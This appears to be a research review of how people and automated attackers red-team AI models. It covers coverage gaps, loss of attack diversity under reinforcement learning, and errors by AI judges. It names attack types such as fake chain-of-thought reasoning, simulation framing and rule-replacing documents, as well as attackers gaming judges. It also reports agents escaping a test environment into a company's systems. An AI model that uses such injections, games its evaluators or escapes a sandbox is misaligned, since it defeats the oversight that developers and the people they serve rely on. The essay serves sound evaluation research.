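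IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which over 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether applications built on AI models would leak protected data. A leak was easier to verify than a bias because the participant had to obtain a specific piece of hidden text. In one comparison, extracting the data from an application in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the same application disclosed its data immediately in response to a simple question. IMDA suggests that the model may not have recognized that different Khmer expressions for secret information meant the same thing.

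That single case can't establish how much weaker safeguards are in Khmer generally, but it does show that a team could spend an hour attacking an application in English and badly misjudge its security. An IMDA official quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* says many safety evaluations still focus on English, even as companies increasingly deploy AI in languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer.

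### Red-teamers' attacks and users' complaints

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method used at Google DeepMind that was meant to spread attacks evenly across the areas of concern, because people with open-ended instructions tend to return to familiar weaknesses. In January 2024, 225 people attacked one of the company's models in 8,360 conversations. A program gave each attacker a randomly assembled set of instructions, which could specify the rule to break, how aggressive to be, a type of use and a demographic group to target. The attacker chose the topic.

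The researchers then took samples from this exercise, Anthropic's 2022 study and the DEF CON challenge, along with real conversations that users of a company's system had flagged for undesired behavior. An algorithm sorted them into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into five of those themes, calculated from the published counts.

| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
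|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |

The first two themes account for almost 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations. Each red-teaming exercise concentrated on different subjects, and none included many conversations about the problems users reported most often.

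The comparison shows that even a large number of attacks by people does not guarantee finding the problems that ordinary users encounter. It doesn't show that red-teamers missed 44% of the harm, because users may flag bad advice or faulty code for being useless rather than dangerous. Users also have little reason to complain when a model helps them with a crime, so developers still need to test for rare but serious misuse, even if it never appears in user reports.

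*STAR* shows how strongly instructions affect coverage. More than half of its sample fell into three themes (gender and racial bias, racism, and medicine) that were among the subjects the organizers had assigned. Weidinger and colleagues found that the conversations were less clustered than those from the earlier exercises. Their method therefore seems useful for searching an area evenly once someone has chosen it.

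### Whether models can fill the gaps

The argument for human testers depends on who takes part. Quaye and colleagues estimate from website traffic that 57.5% of their participants were in North America, 20.7% in Asia and 12.9% in Europe, with almost none in Africa or Oceania. They recruited mainly among academics and held events at American universities. Weidinger and colleagues note that most participants in earlier red-teaming studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. Most attacks were also in English.

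Professional teams can be just as narrow. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who do red-teaming or related work in China. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. The interviews showed that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after a product's release, and that red-teaming often paid too little attention to users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) recommends public exercises that recruit from a whole country or region, and uses Singapore's as one model. This would help, but IMDA acknowledges that 54 experts can't represent every community in nine countries.

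An automated attacker has no such recruitment problem. A developer can tell it to write in dozens of languages and to imitate people of different ages, jobs and beliefs. This should work well for some failures. The Khmer leak required only a simple question, and a program can check for the hidden text because the check requires no knowledge of Khmer culture. Translating existing attacks into many languages would be an easy way to look for more leaks of this kind.

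Caste bias is harder to test for because the attacker has to know which names, foods or occupations people associate with a caste, and the judge has to recognize an insult that the model's reply only implies. If the judge misses it, the automated attacker gets no reward and tries other attacks. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests based on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that models still struggled with culturally nuanced risks and often failed to distinguish sensitive material from material that was clearly safe or clearly harmful. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) also found weaknesses in how models handle toxic content in Singapore's less widely used languages.

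These results concern models that detect or resist harmful content, not models that search for new attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about automated red-teaming. A model might write a good attack in Malay even if it is a poor judge of the reply. But if the attacker and the judge come from similar models, they may well have the same gaps in knowledge, and adding more personas would not reveal them. IMDA is nevertheless exploring automation because human testing takes so many resources, and it plans to build new benchmarks from the examples people found.

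People may not always have to write the list of possible failures. After DEF CON in 2024, CSET observed that the software then available for automating attacks couldn't help users decide which flaws to look for. Models can now suggest attack goals, as OpenAI's early work on brainstorming showed. A developer could test how good those suggestions are by asking a model and a varied group of people to write separate lists before a product's release. The developer could then check users' reports over the following months to see which list included more of the failures that occurred.

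## Diversity of attacks

A thousand successful rewordings of the same attack show the developer only one weakness. This matters most when the developer trains a model on the attacks, because the model may learn to resist that attack and remain vulnerable to others. Repetition also distorts the attack success rate, which can drop sharply after a single fix even though the model's other weaknesses remain.

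Attacks can cover every harm on a list and still lack diversity if they all use the same trick. They can also be diverse and cover only one harm, as when an attacker finds twenty different ways to cause it.

### Measuring diversity

The most common measure of diversity uses embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the average distance over all pairs of attacks measures how varied the set is.

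A repetitive set of attacks can have the same average distance between attacks as a varied one. If a set has fifty copies each of two attacks that are 0.6 apart, the average distance is about 0.3, the same as for a hundred different attacks that are each 0.3 from all the others. Subject matter also affects the average, because the same trick applied to a bomb and a bank robbery gives two quite different texts.

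Counting clusters would distinguish those two sets. Researchers link attacks whose similarity exceeds a threshold and count the resulting clusters, but the count depends on the threshold. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used 0.9 for the spring 2025 competition, while Dziemian and colleagues used 0.8 for the later one. A chain of small changes can also put two attacks that have little in common in the same cluster.

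A third approach sorts attacks into named strategy types, such as role play or claims of authority, and measures how evenly they are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks in type $i$ and there are $k$ types, the normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

The normalized entropy of attack types is 0 if every attack belongs to one type and 1 if all types are equally common. With eight types, an even split between two of them gives one third. This measure doesn't capture differences within a type or strategies missing from the list of types.

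All three measures describe the text of an attack, not the weakness it exploits. Dziemian and colleagues provide some evidence about the weaknesses by replaying attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks collected on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The two sets of attacks probably differ in something more important than wording.

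### Why rewarding success reduces variety

Suppose an attacker uses two methods equally often, and one works 60% of the time and the other 50%. Its overall success rate is 55%, which would rise to 60% if it dropped the weaker method. Rewarding only success therefore pushes the attacker to abandon a method that works half the time. The same happens more slowly when the gap between the methods is smaller. Rare methods can also disappear by chance, since training can reward only the attacks that the attacker happens to write.

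A defender that learns to resist an attacker's most common method should counteract the attacker's loss of variety. An earlier study reported that attackers still lose variety when they train alongside such a defender, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether this happens. Both models were small by current standards. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the defender was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

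In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged the defender's replies, and the attacker trained on a reward of 1 for each successful attack and 0 for each failure. The attacker went through this process twice before the defender trained on the successful attacks. After 12 rounds, the attacker had received 24 updates and the defender 12.

After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Tava used these to calculate attack diversity retention (ADR):

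$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates, and $d_b(0)$ is the same average for the untrained attacker. Comparing only attacks on the same request keeps differences in subject between requests from affecting the result. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if the ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75, provided the attacker was still working properly and its success rate had risen by at least ten percentage points.

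| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 95% interval after 12 rounds | 0.57–0.70 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Requests broken at the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests broken at the first attempt, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds, though Run 1 missed it by only 0.004 after eight. The success rates are for attacks on the original defender, so they show how much the attacker improved. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling, with the ADR reaching 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other.

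Tava decided to end the runs earlier than planned, partly because of the budget, after the ADR intervals in all three had dropped below 0.75. Stopping then can catch a temporary dip. In Run 1, the ADR had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Tava drew new attacks for the final check, but 47% to 74% of them matched attacks from the previous check, so the final check was not very independent. The reported figures may therefore be somewhat too low. But variety had been declining for many updates in every run, so the stopping point is unlikely to explain a loss of more than a third.

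The attacks also got longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ADRs to between 0.68 and 0.72. In Run 2, attacks grew only 16% longer but lost as much variety as in the other runs, which suggests length was not the main cause of the loss.

Run 1 and Run 3 had almost the same ADR, but Run 3's successful attacks were much more varied by strategy type. By the end of Run 1, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in Run 3, where three other types each accounted for between 17% and 30%.

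### Where the narrowing starts

Tava's follow-up study compared three versions of the training, with one run of each.

| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps learning | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender keeps learning, attacker learns at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.71 |

The adapting defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates. The slower attacker kept more variety, but this was partly because it had made less progress. After 12 updates, 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% for the attacker at the normal rate.

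Tava also reexamined 72 updates from the first three runs. In every one, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Training makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch should be less varied too. Attacks that resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. By the last few updates against the learning defender, over 80% of the attacks in each batch began with the same four words. A measure based on shared three-word phrases barely changed because the rest of the wording still varied, so a developer relying on that measure alone would have missed the narrowing.

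These results suggest that the narrowing starts with the reward for success, but Tava did not test this by changing the reward. Each version was run only once, so some of the early differences could be due to chance. The version with a learning defender and the version with a fixed one were identical for the first two updates, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. A single classifier judged every attack, so the attacker may have learned what that classifier tended to label a success.

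Padmakumar and colleagues found a milder effect in April 2026 with their 8-billion-parameter attacker. They report that reinforcement learning "does not automatically improve diversity". On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so higher success doesn't require less variety. Padmakumar's prompts may have helped keep the attacks varied, since each one included a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request, while Tava's prompts left the choice of strategy to the attacker.

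### Keeping an attacker varied

**Novelty rewards.** The simplest remedy adds a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones:

$$r = s + \lambda n$$

Here $s$ is the reward for success, $n$ measures novelty and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts. The attacker still settles on a few kinds of attack if $\lambda$ is too low, and if it is too high, the attacker can get a high reward by writing strange text that never works. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an early example of this approach.

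Padmakumar and colleagues gave a bonus for attacks that differed from a stored set written by the untrained model. In one setup, this increased both variety and success on goals the attacker had not trained on. When they added the bonus to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They had given success and novelty equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights. An attacker could also keep earning the bonus by repeating one style unlike anything in the stored set. The running list of used strategies in *PIPETTE* prevents this, provided the system detects reworded versions of old strategies.

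**Sampling in proportion to reward.** *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) used a training method that aims to produce each attack in proportion to its reward instead of favoring those with the highest reward. In the earlier example, such an attacker would use its two methods in a ratio of 6 to 5. After this training and a final step that reinforced the most successful attacks, the attacker's success rate rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

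The starting point was the same 1.7-billion-parameter attacker, trained only on example attacks. Ozcam and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of the added variety came from the sampling. They also compared attacks on different subjects with one another, so a wider range of subjects would have lowered the similarity even if the method of attack stayed the same.

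The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues is a quality-diversity search. It keeps the best attack in each cell of a grid. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, uses a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a fairly weak attack can survive if it is the best of its kind. Researchers can also use the empty cells to decide where to search next. But the grid preserves only the differences its designers chose to include, and each cell holds just one attack.

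OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to keep its attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues observed that attackers trained against an unchanging defender were more likely to settle on a few strategies, which fits Tava's results. They report that GPT-Red's attacks were strongly diverse even within a single environment, but they base this on "qualitative inspection" and give no figure to compare with Tava's. GPT-Red also follows broad guidance about strategy, so an operator can ask for a different kind of attack. This takes little extra work once the attacker exists, but it only produces strategies that the operator can think of and describe.

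### How varied a crowd's attacks are

In the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategy types. A language model first labeled each attack with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. An algorithm clustered these, another model condensed the clusters into a short list, and the researchers edited that list by hand. The number of types depends on how finely the researchers sorted the attacks, so comparing it with Tava's seven does not show whether the crowd's attacks were more varied.

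The most successful type, fake chain of thought, worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Attempts had four labels on average, so it is hard to credit a success to any one of them. The best strategies also depended on the agent, and the top-three lists for tool-using, coding and computer-use agents had only one entry in common. Varied scenarios may therefore increase the diversity of attacks in a competition more than a larger crowd would.

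Dziemian and colleagues also looked for nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups.

| Type of attack | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends that the agent is in a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses formatting to make false rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
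| Invents special modes for interpreting the rules | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless material and then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Each of the four people who wrote a group alone kept returning to a single idea, so the crowd's variety depended on having different people. If the person who wrote the first group had not taken part, the organizers might never have learned that one attack could work in 21 scenarios.

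Each of them behaved much like an attacker trained only on success, finding something that worked and reusing it. Leaderboards encourage this. In the spring 2025 competition, one short template broke 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with only the harmful request changed each time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the competition's several leaderboards as encouraging diverse strategies, but no prize depended on an attack being different. The bounties for breaking a model first may have encouraged variety indirectly, since the usual methods had presumably failed on any model still unbroken.

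Copying is harder to measure. For the last group, submission times could show which of the nine people used the attack first, but not where the others got it. Copying is also useful because it shows how widely a good attack works. An organizer could get that information without paying for repeats by automatically replaying each new attack on every model and rewarding people only for the original.

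None of these studies applies the same measure to a crowd and a trained attacker. A researcher could take equal numbers of successful attacks from each in the same scenarios, then use one embedding model to calculate the average distance between the attacks in each set. The comparison should also report how many people or separate training runs produced each set, because the average distance can be the same whether one attacker used ten tricks or ten attackers each repeated a different one.

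### Did GPT-Red discover a new kind of attack?

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (July 2026), OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found a class of attack they had never seen. They call it a "fake chain of thought", the same name that Dziemian and colleagues gave to the crowd's most successful strategy. The attack imitates a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions.

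Human competitors used attacks of this type earlier.

| Date | Attacker | Description |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | People in the spring competition | Text that imitates the model's internal reasoning and gives invented reasons for a forbidden action |
| Late 2025 | People in the indirect-injection competition | False reasoning steps in material that the agent reads |
| Not stated | GPT-Red | A search result that imitates the defender's reasoning, cites an invented policy and includes a command |

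*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the spring 2025 version "faux reasoning", lists it among the most common strategies, and gives an example that succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers tried to convince the model that it had already considered and approved the request. Wallace and colleagues describe essentially the same mechanism in GPT-Red's attack.

OpenAI has not said when GPT-Red found the attack. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues wrote that they had trained earlier versions of GPT-Red over the previous six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. The first of these versions therefore probably dates from around the end of 2025, more than half a year after the spring competition.

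Wallace and colleagues make a narrower claim than The Next Web reports. In a footnote, they say the attack was "independently novel" when they discovered it, and they credit Ye and colleagues, whose paper is from March 2026, with finding it at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues cite both competitions but don't mention that people had used this type of attack in them. OpenAI sponsored the spring competition, though its GPT-Red researchers may not have seen the attacks.

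GPT-Red may have found this class of attack without help, although the attack already existed. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, such attacks appeared only later in training, after simpler ones had stopped working, which suggests that the attacker learned their value by trial and error. However, the original training data of the models OpenAI started from may have included descriptions of the technique, and Wallace and colleagues do not report checking for this. GPT-Red's version may also have new details. It sometimes had access to everything the defender did during a trial run, which may have helped it imitate that model's reasoning more closely than a competitor could.

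The case is good evidence that a trained attacker can arrive at one of the most effective strategies people use, but not that GPT-Red finds kinds of attack that people miss. To show that it does, OpenAI would need people who know the full records of earlier competitions to check GPT-Red's attacks against those records and look for strategies that appear in neither them nor the published literature.

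## Quality control of attacks and verdicts

An attack counts as a success only if a judge decides that it worked. The judge's mistakes therefore affect success rates and any estimates of coverage and diversity based on successful attacks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

### From attempt to verdict

In the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates by comparing a short fingerprint of each attack's text. Changing one character produces a new fingerprint, so lightly edited copies stayed in the results.

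A program first judged each attack by checking what the agent had done. In the tool scenarios, it compared each of the agent's tool calls with the one the attacker was supposed to trigger. For coding agents, it looked for a particular command or a change to particular files, and for agents operating a computer, it looked for an action such as opening a certain web address. Persuasive wording can't affect such a check, but the program could miss the same harm done in a way the designers hadn't listed.

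A language model then scored the agent's final reply on one to three criteria, such as whether the reply concealed the attack. This judge received the conversation without the attacker's text and was instructed to ignore the agent's earlier turns and reasoning. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program, and 2 used only the language model.

Dziemian and colleagues used a passing threshold of above 7 out of 10 and did not tune it on the new data. Their sample scoring guides label scores of 7 and 8 as "success", so a reply that scores exactly 7 is a success according to the guides but does not pass if the threshold is read literally. Recalculating the results with thresholds of 6 and 8 would show how much they depend on this choice.

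The AI judge had a large effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the criteria in only about 53% of those cases, so the attack success rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in only 23.7% of the cases where the model carried out the harmful action. Its attack success rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures are the relevant ones for a company worried about stolen files, whether or not the user notices the theft.

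### Appeals and reruns

In spring 2025, experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals against the AI judges' verdicts. According to Gray Swan's rules, they also helped calibrate the judges, and an attack accepted on appeal kept its original submission time, which mattered for the first-break bounties. After its 2025 DEF CON contest closed, Gray Swan had human judges review disputed attacks. GSMA, by contrast, made its own decisions final and reserved the right to change the judging criteria without notice.

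Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because participants have no reason to complain when a judge wrongly accepts one. An organizer who relies on appeals will therefore tend to count too many successes, unless people also check a sample of the accepted attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an automated check, in which the organizers filtered the accepted attacks with a stricter AI judge before turning the spring results into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks.

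Reruns test whether an attack works reliably. The late-2025 competition was too large for the organizers to evaluate each attack more than once per model, but they later reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. At least half of those that had broken Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. The rate was similar for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL, so successes against the strongest models don't seem to have depended more on luck.

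An attack that fails on a rerun may still have exposed a real weakness, because a model's replies vary from run to run and an attacker who can try many times doesn't need every attempt to work. But the judge may also have wrongly marked the first attempt as a success, and a failed rerun can't show which explanation is right.

Luck affects the attack success rate less than it affects the share of scenarios broken. Some failed attacks would have worked on another run, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out in the success rate. But a scenario counts as broken after one lucky success, no matter how many attacks fail. The organizers of DEF CON's 2024 exercise set a stricter standard, requiring participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output, according to CSET.

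### When real successes are rare

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts against a model and 0.5% of them, or 500, succeed. The judge recognizes all 500 but also labels 0.5% of the 99,500 failures as successes, which adds about 498 false ones. Only about half of the roughly 998 reported successes are real. The table compares this model with a weaker one, using the same judge.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
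|---|---|---|
| Real successes in 100,000 attempts | 500 | 8,500 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 498 | 458 |
| True success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Reported success rate | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Share of reported successes that are real | 50% | 95% |

The judge's mistakes double the reported success rate of attacks on the strong model but barely change the rate for the weak model. The true success rate is 17 times as high for the weak model as for the strong one, but the reported rate is only nine times as high. If the strong model's developer fixed every weakness, the reported rate would still be 0.5%.

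With $\alpha$, $t$ and $f$ as before (the true success rate, the share of real successes recognized and the share of failures wrongly passed), the share of reported successes that are real is

$$\frac{t\alpha}{t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)}$$

An organizer who knows $t$ and $f$ can also work back from the reported rate $m$ to the true one:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

This correction is very sensitive to $f$ when successes are rare. If the judge in the example recognizes every real success but the organizer knows only that $f$ is between 0.3% and 0.7%, the true success rate could also be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.7%. Measuring $f$ to within about 0.2 percentage points would require people to check the judge's verdicts on roughly 5,000 known failures.

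Having people review the 998 reported successes and discard the false ones would take less work, but it would not find successes that the judge missed. If the judge missed 100 of the 500 real successes, they would be spread among more than 99,000 rejected attempts, and a random sample of 1,000 rejections would contain only one on average.

Checking the agent's actions with a program first helps much more. Suppose the agent carries out the harmful action in 2,000 of the 100,000 attempts, including all 500 real successes. The AI judge then assesses only those 2,000 and wrongly passes about eight of the 1,500 failures among them, so over 98% of the reported successes are real. When the harm is in what a model says, there may be no such program, and the AI judge has to assess every reply.

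If the judge's mistakes were independent, requiring each attack to succeed twice would also remove most false successes, leaving only two or three of the 498. But if real successes work again only half the time, it would remove about 250 of the 500 real ones too. A judge that misreads a certain kind of reply will probably misread it again, so more than two or three false successes would survive.

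An error rate of 0.5% would be good by current standards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It was built to find misuse in everyday conversations, but a red-teaming judge with the same rates would report 390 real successes and 995 false ones in the example, so only 28% of its reported successes would be real.

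### How attackers exploit a judge

Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges have the same weaknesses as the models they assess. An attacker can find text that a judge misclassifies, or learn to get a high score without achieving the real goal. Their own attacker raised its score by repeating a target phrase, because models tend to continue a repeated pattern. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scores that closely match real success and reading the attacks instead of relying on one number.

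Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it also rewards attacks whose replies the judge misclassifies. The judge's average error rate can then be misleading, because the attacker concentrates on the cases where the judge is wrong. Using a different judge for the final test, as Padmakumar and colleagues did, reveals the problem unless both judges make the same mistakes.

Immediate feedback helps human attackers improve their attacks, but it also teaches them what the judge accepts. Someone who gets points for a borderline reply has an incentive to elicit more like it. In spring 2025, Gray Swan's rules required the model itself to produce most of the harmful content, so that participants couldn't score by writing the content themselves and getting the model to repeat it.

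In late 2025, the AI judge did not see the attacker's text, so an attacker could not address it directly. But the attacker's words could still reach the judge through the agent's reply. In one common strategy, attackers dictated what the agent should tell the user, and this worked in 3.9% of the attempts that used it. This is partly realistic, since a real user would read the same reply, but an attacker could also tailor the wording to the judge's criteria.

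### Human judges at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes DEF CON's 2024 exercise, in which human judges made all the decisions, from the judges' side. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and replies. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so the developer helped judge complaints about its own model. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports.

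Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation. They began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. Most reports failed these checks, usually because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic problem.

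The judges changed their standards during the event. On the first day, they introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept $500 bounties for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so at the end of that day the judges stopped paying $50 bounties for them. One security engineer disliked both the original standard and the later change, but later demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early payments.

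Changing the rules probably improved the reports, but it also made the number of accepted reports a poor measure of OLMo's safety, because the same jailbreak could earn money on the first day but not on the second.

Human judges could also notice problems with the test itself. While reading reports, they discovered that the organizers had set up WildGuard more permissively than intended. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply, which made jailbreaks easier. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The documentation appeared to allow this use, so an automatic judge that looked only for broken rules would have had no rule to apply. The developers changed the documentation in response.

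### When people disagree about harm

The DEF CON judges often had to decide whether a reply was harmful, which sometimes depended on why the user was asking. Cultures also differ on what counts as harmful, and a depiction of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Some reports required specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues think they were able to handle every report partly because the participants had similar backgrounds, and they expect that a wider public would raise more varied problems.

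Anthropic's guide gives another example, a request for the right dose of a drug, which may be innocent but carries a high risk of accidental harm. One judge may picture a nurse asking and another a confused patient, so they can reach different verdicts even when they agree on every fact about the reply.

Discussion and careful selection can raise agreement above the low level in Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers, but some disagreement remains. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers rated proposals for AI safety research and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the resulting choices only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5 matched these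 choices 60% of the time.

Judging research proposals is different from judging harm, so these percentages don't apply to red-teaming. But they suggest that an AI judge may do much worse on matters of opinion than on questions with clear answers. The selection also removed many of the hardest cases. A red-teaming competition can't do that without ignoring some attacks.

Individual judges can also be inconsistent over time. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight reports at an AI safety event, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level during the judging. This is one person's experience, but organizers can easily check for such drift by giving judges the reports in different random orders and including a few that they have already scored.

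When judges disagree about values, a majority vote can hide the disagreement. Suppose 20% of replies seem harmful to every judge and 45% seem harmful to at least one. A developer learns more from both figures than from a single majority-vote rate of 30%, especially if the judges who object mostly belong to the group that the replies describe. Organizers can avoid much of this problem by testing for specific actions, such as sending a file to an outsider, but then they leave out harms such as bias and bad advice.

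### Spam, careless work and extra accounts

Organizers also have to check the participants' work. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide their failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data.

Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the reports, can filter participants by their past record. McGregor and colleagues recommend this for larger online events and would block people whose arguments contradict their data. This should reduce spam, but a strict filter would also exclude talented newcomers, and might have excluded the lawyer who became the best performer on the original Arena.

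Extra accounts are a problem wherever prizes depend on who a participant is. The newcomers' prizes in spring 2025, for example, gave experienced participants a reason to pose as beginners. One person with two accounts also looks like two independent attackers, which distorts any estimate of coverage based on how many people found each type of failure. Gray Swan's general terms limit everyone to one account and normally forbid participants to share attacks until the organizers have awarded the prizes. Friends who swap attacks privately would be harder to catch than someone who registers twice.

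### Attacks that an AI model wrote

Paid participants may use an AI model to do their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarize research abstracts. They combined keystroke records with a classifier trained to recognize AI-written summaries. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste reduced the estimated share by about half. These figures come from the early months of ChatGPT's popularity and from a task that a model could easily do, so they are a poor guide to how many red-teamers use AI today.

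At least some human competitors use AI models to write their attacks. In an article Gray Swan published, a competitor describes a 4,225-word attack and says Claude wrote the text on request. A model can produce that much text in a minute or two, while typing it by hand would take hours.

AI-written attacks are probably harder to detect than AI-written summaries. Many attacks are meant to imitate system messages, formal documents or a model's reasoning, so an attack written entirely by a person can look machine-made. Records of pasting are also unreliable evidence, because careful participants may draft their own attacks in another program, and cheats can retype what a model wrote.

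AI detectors can also lead to false accusations. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 attacks, and that a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag 45 human-written attacks. If each attack came from a different person, more than a third of the people flagged would be falsely accused. An organizer could reasonably use such a detector to estimate how common AI use is, but not to disqualify people without other evidence.

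The rules also differ within the same platform. Gray Swan's general terms ban automated tools, but the rules of its *Proving Ground* let participants use AI to help write attacks, as long as they send each message themselves. Both sets of rules keep scripts from flooding the platform, but only the general terms require human-written attacks.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants in a prompt-injection contest, an average of about 248 each. Readers can't tell from the number of submissions alone how many a person wrote without help.

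### A person driving each agent

The rules of the Arena, which Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026, require a human participant to drive each AI agent being tested. Kahn reports that if Gray Swan catches anyone ignoring an agent's misbehavior, it bars them from that competition and future ones.

The rule seems to be mainly about safety. Kahn describes it alongside Gray Swan's efforts to keep agents from escaping their test environments. Schipper recounts that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment that July and spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Requiring a person to watch each agent makes someone responsible for stopping it. But a participant could supervise an agent closely while another AI model wrote the attacks, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the results measure human skill.

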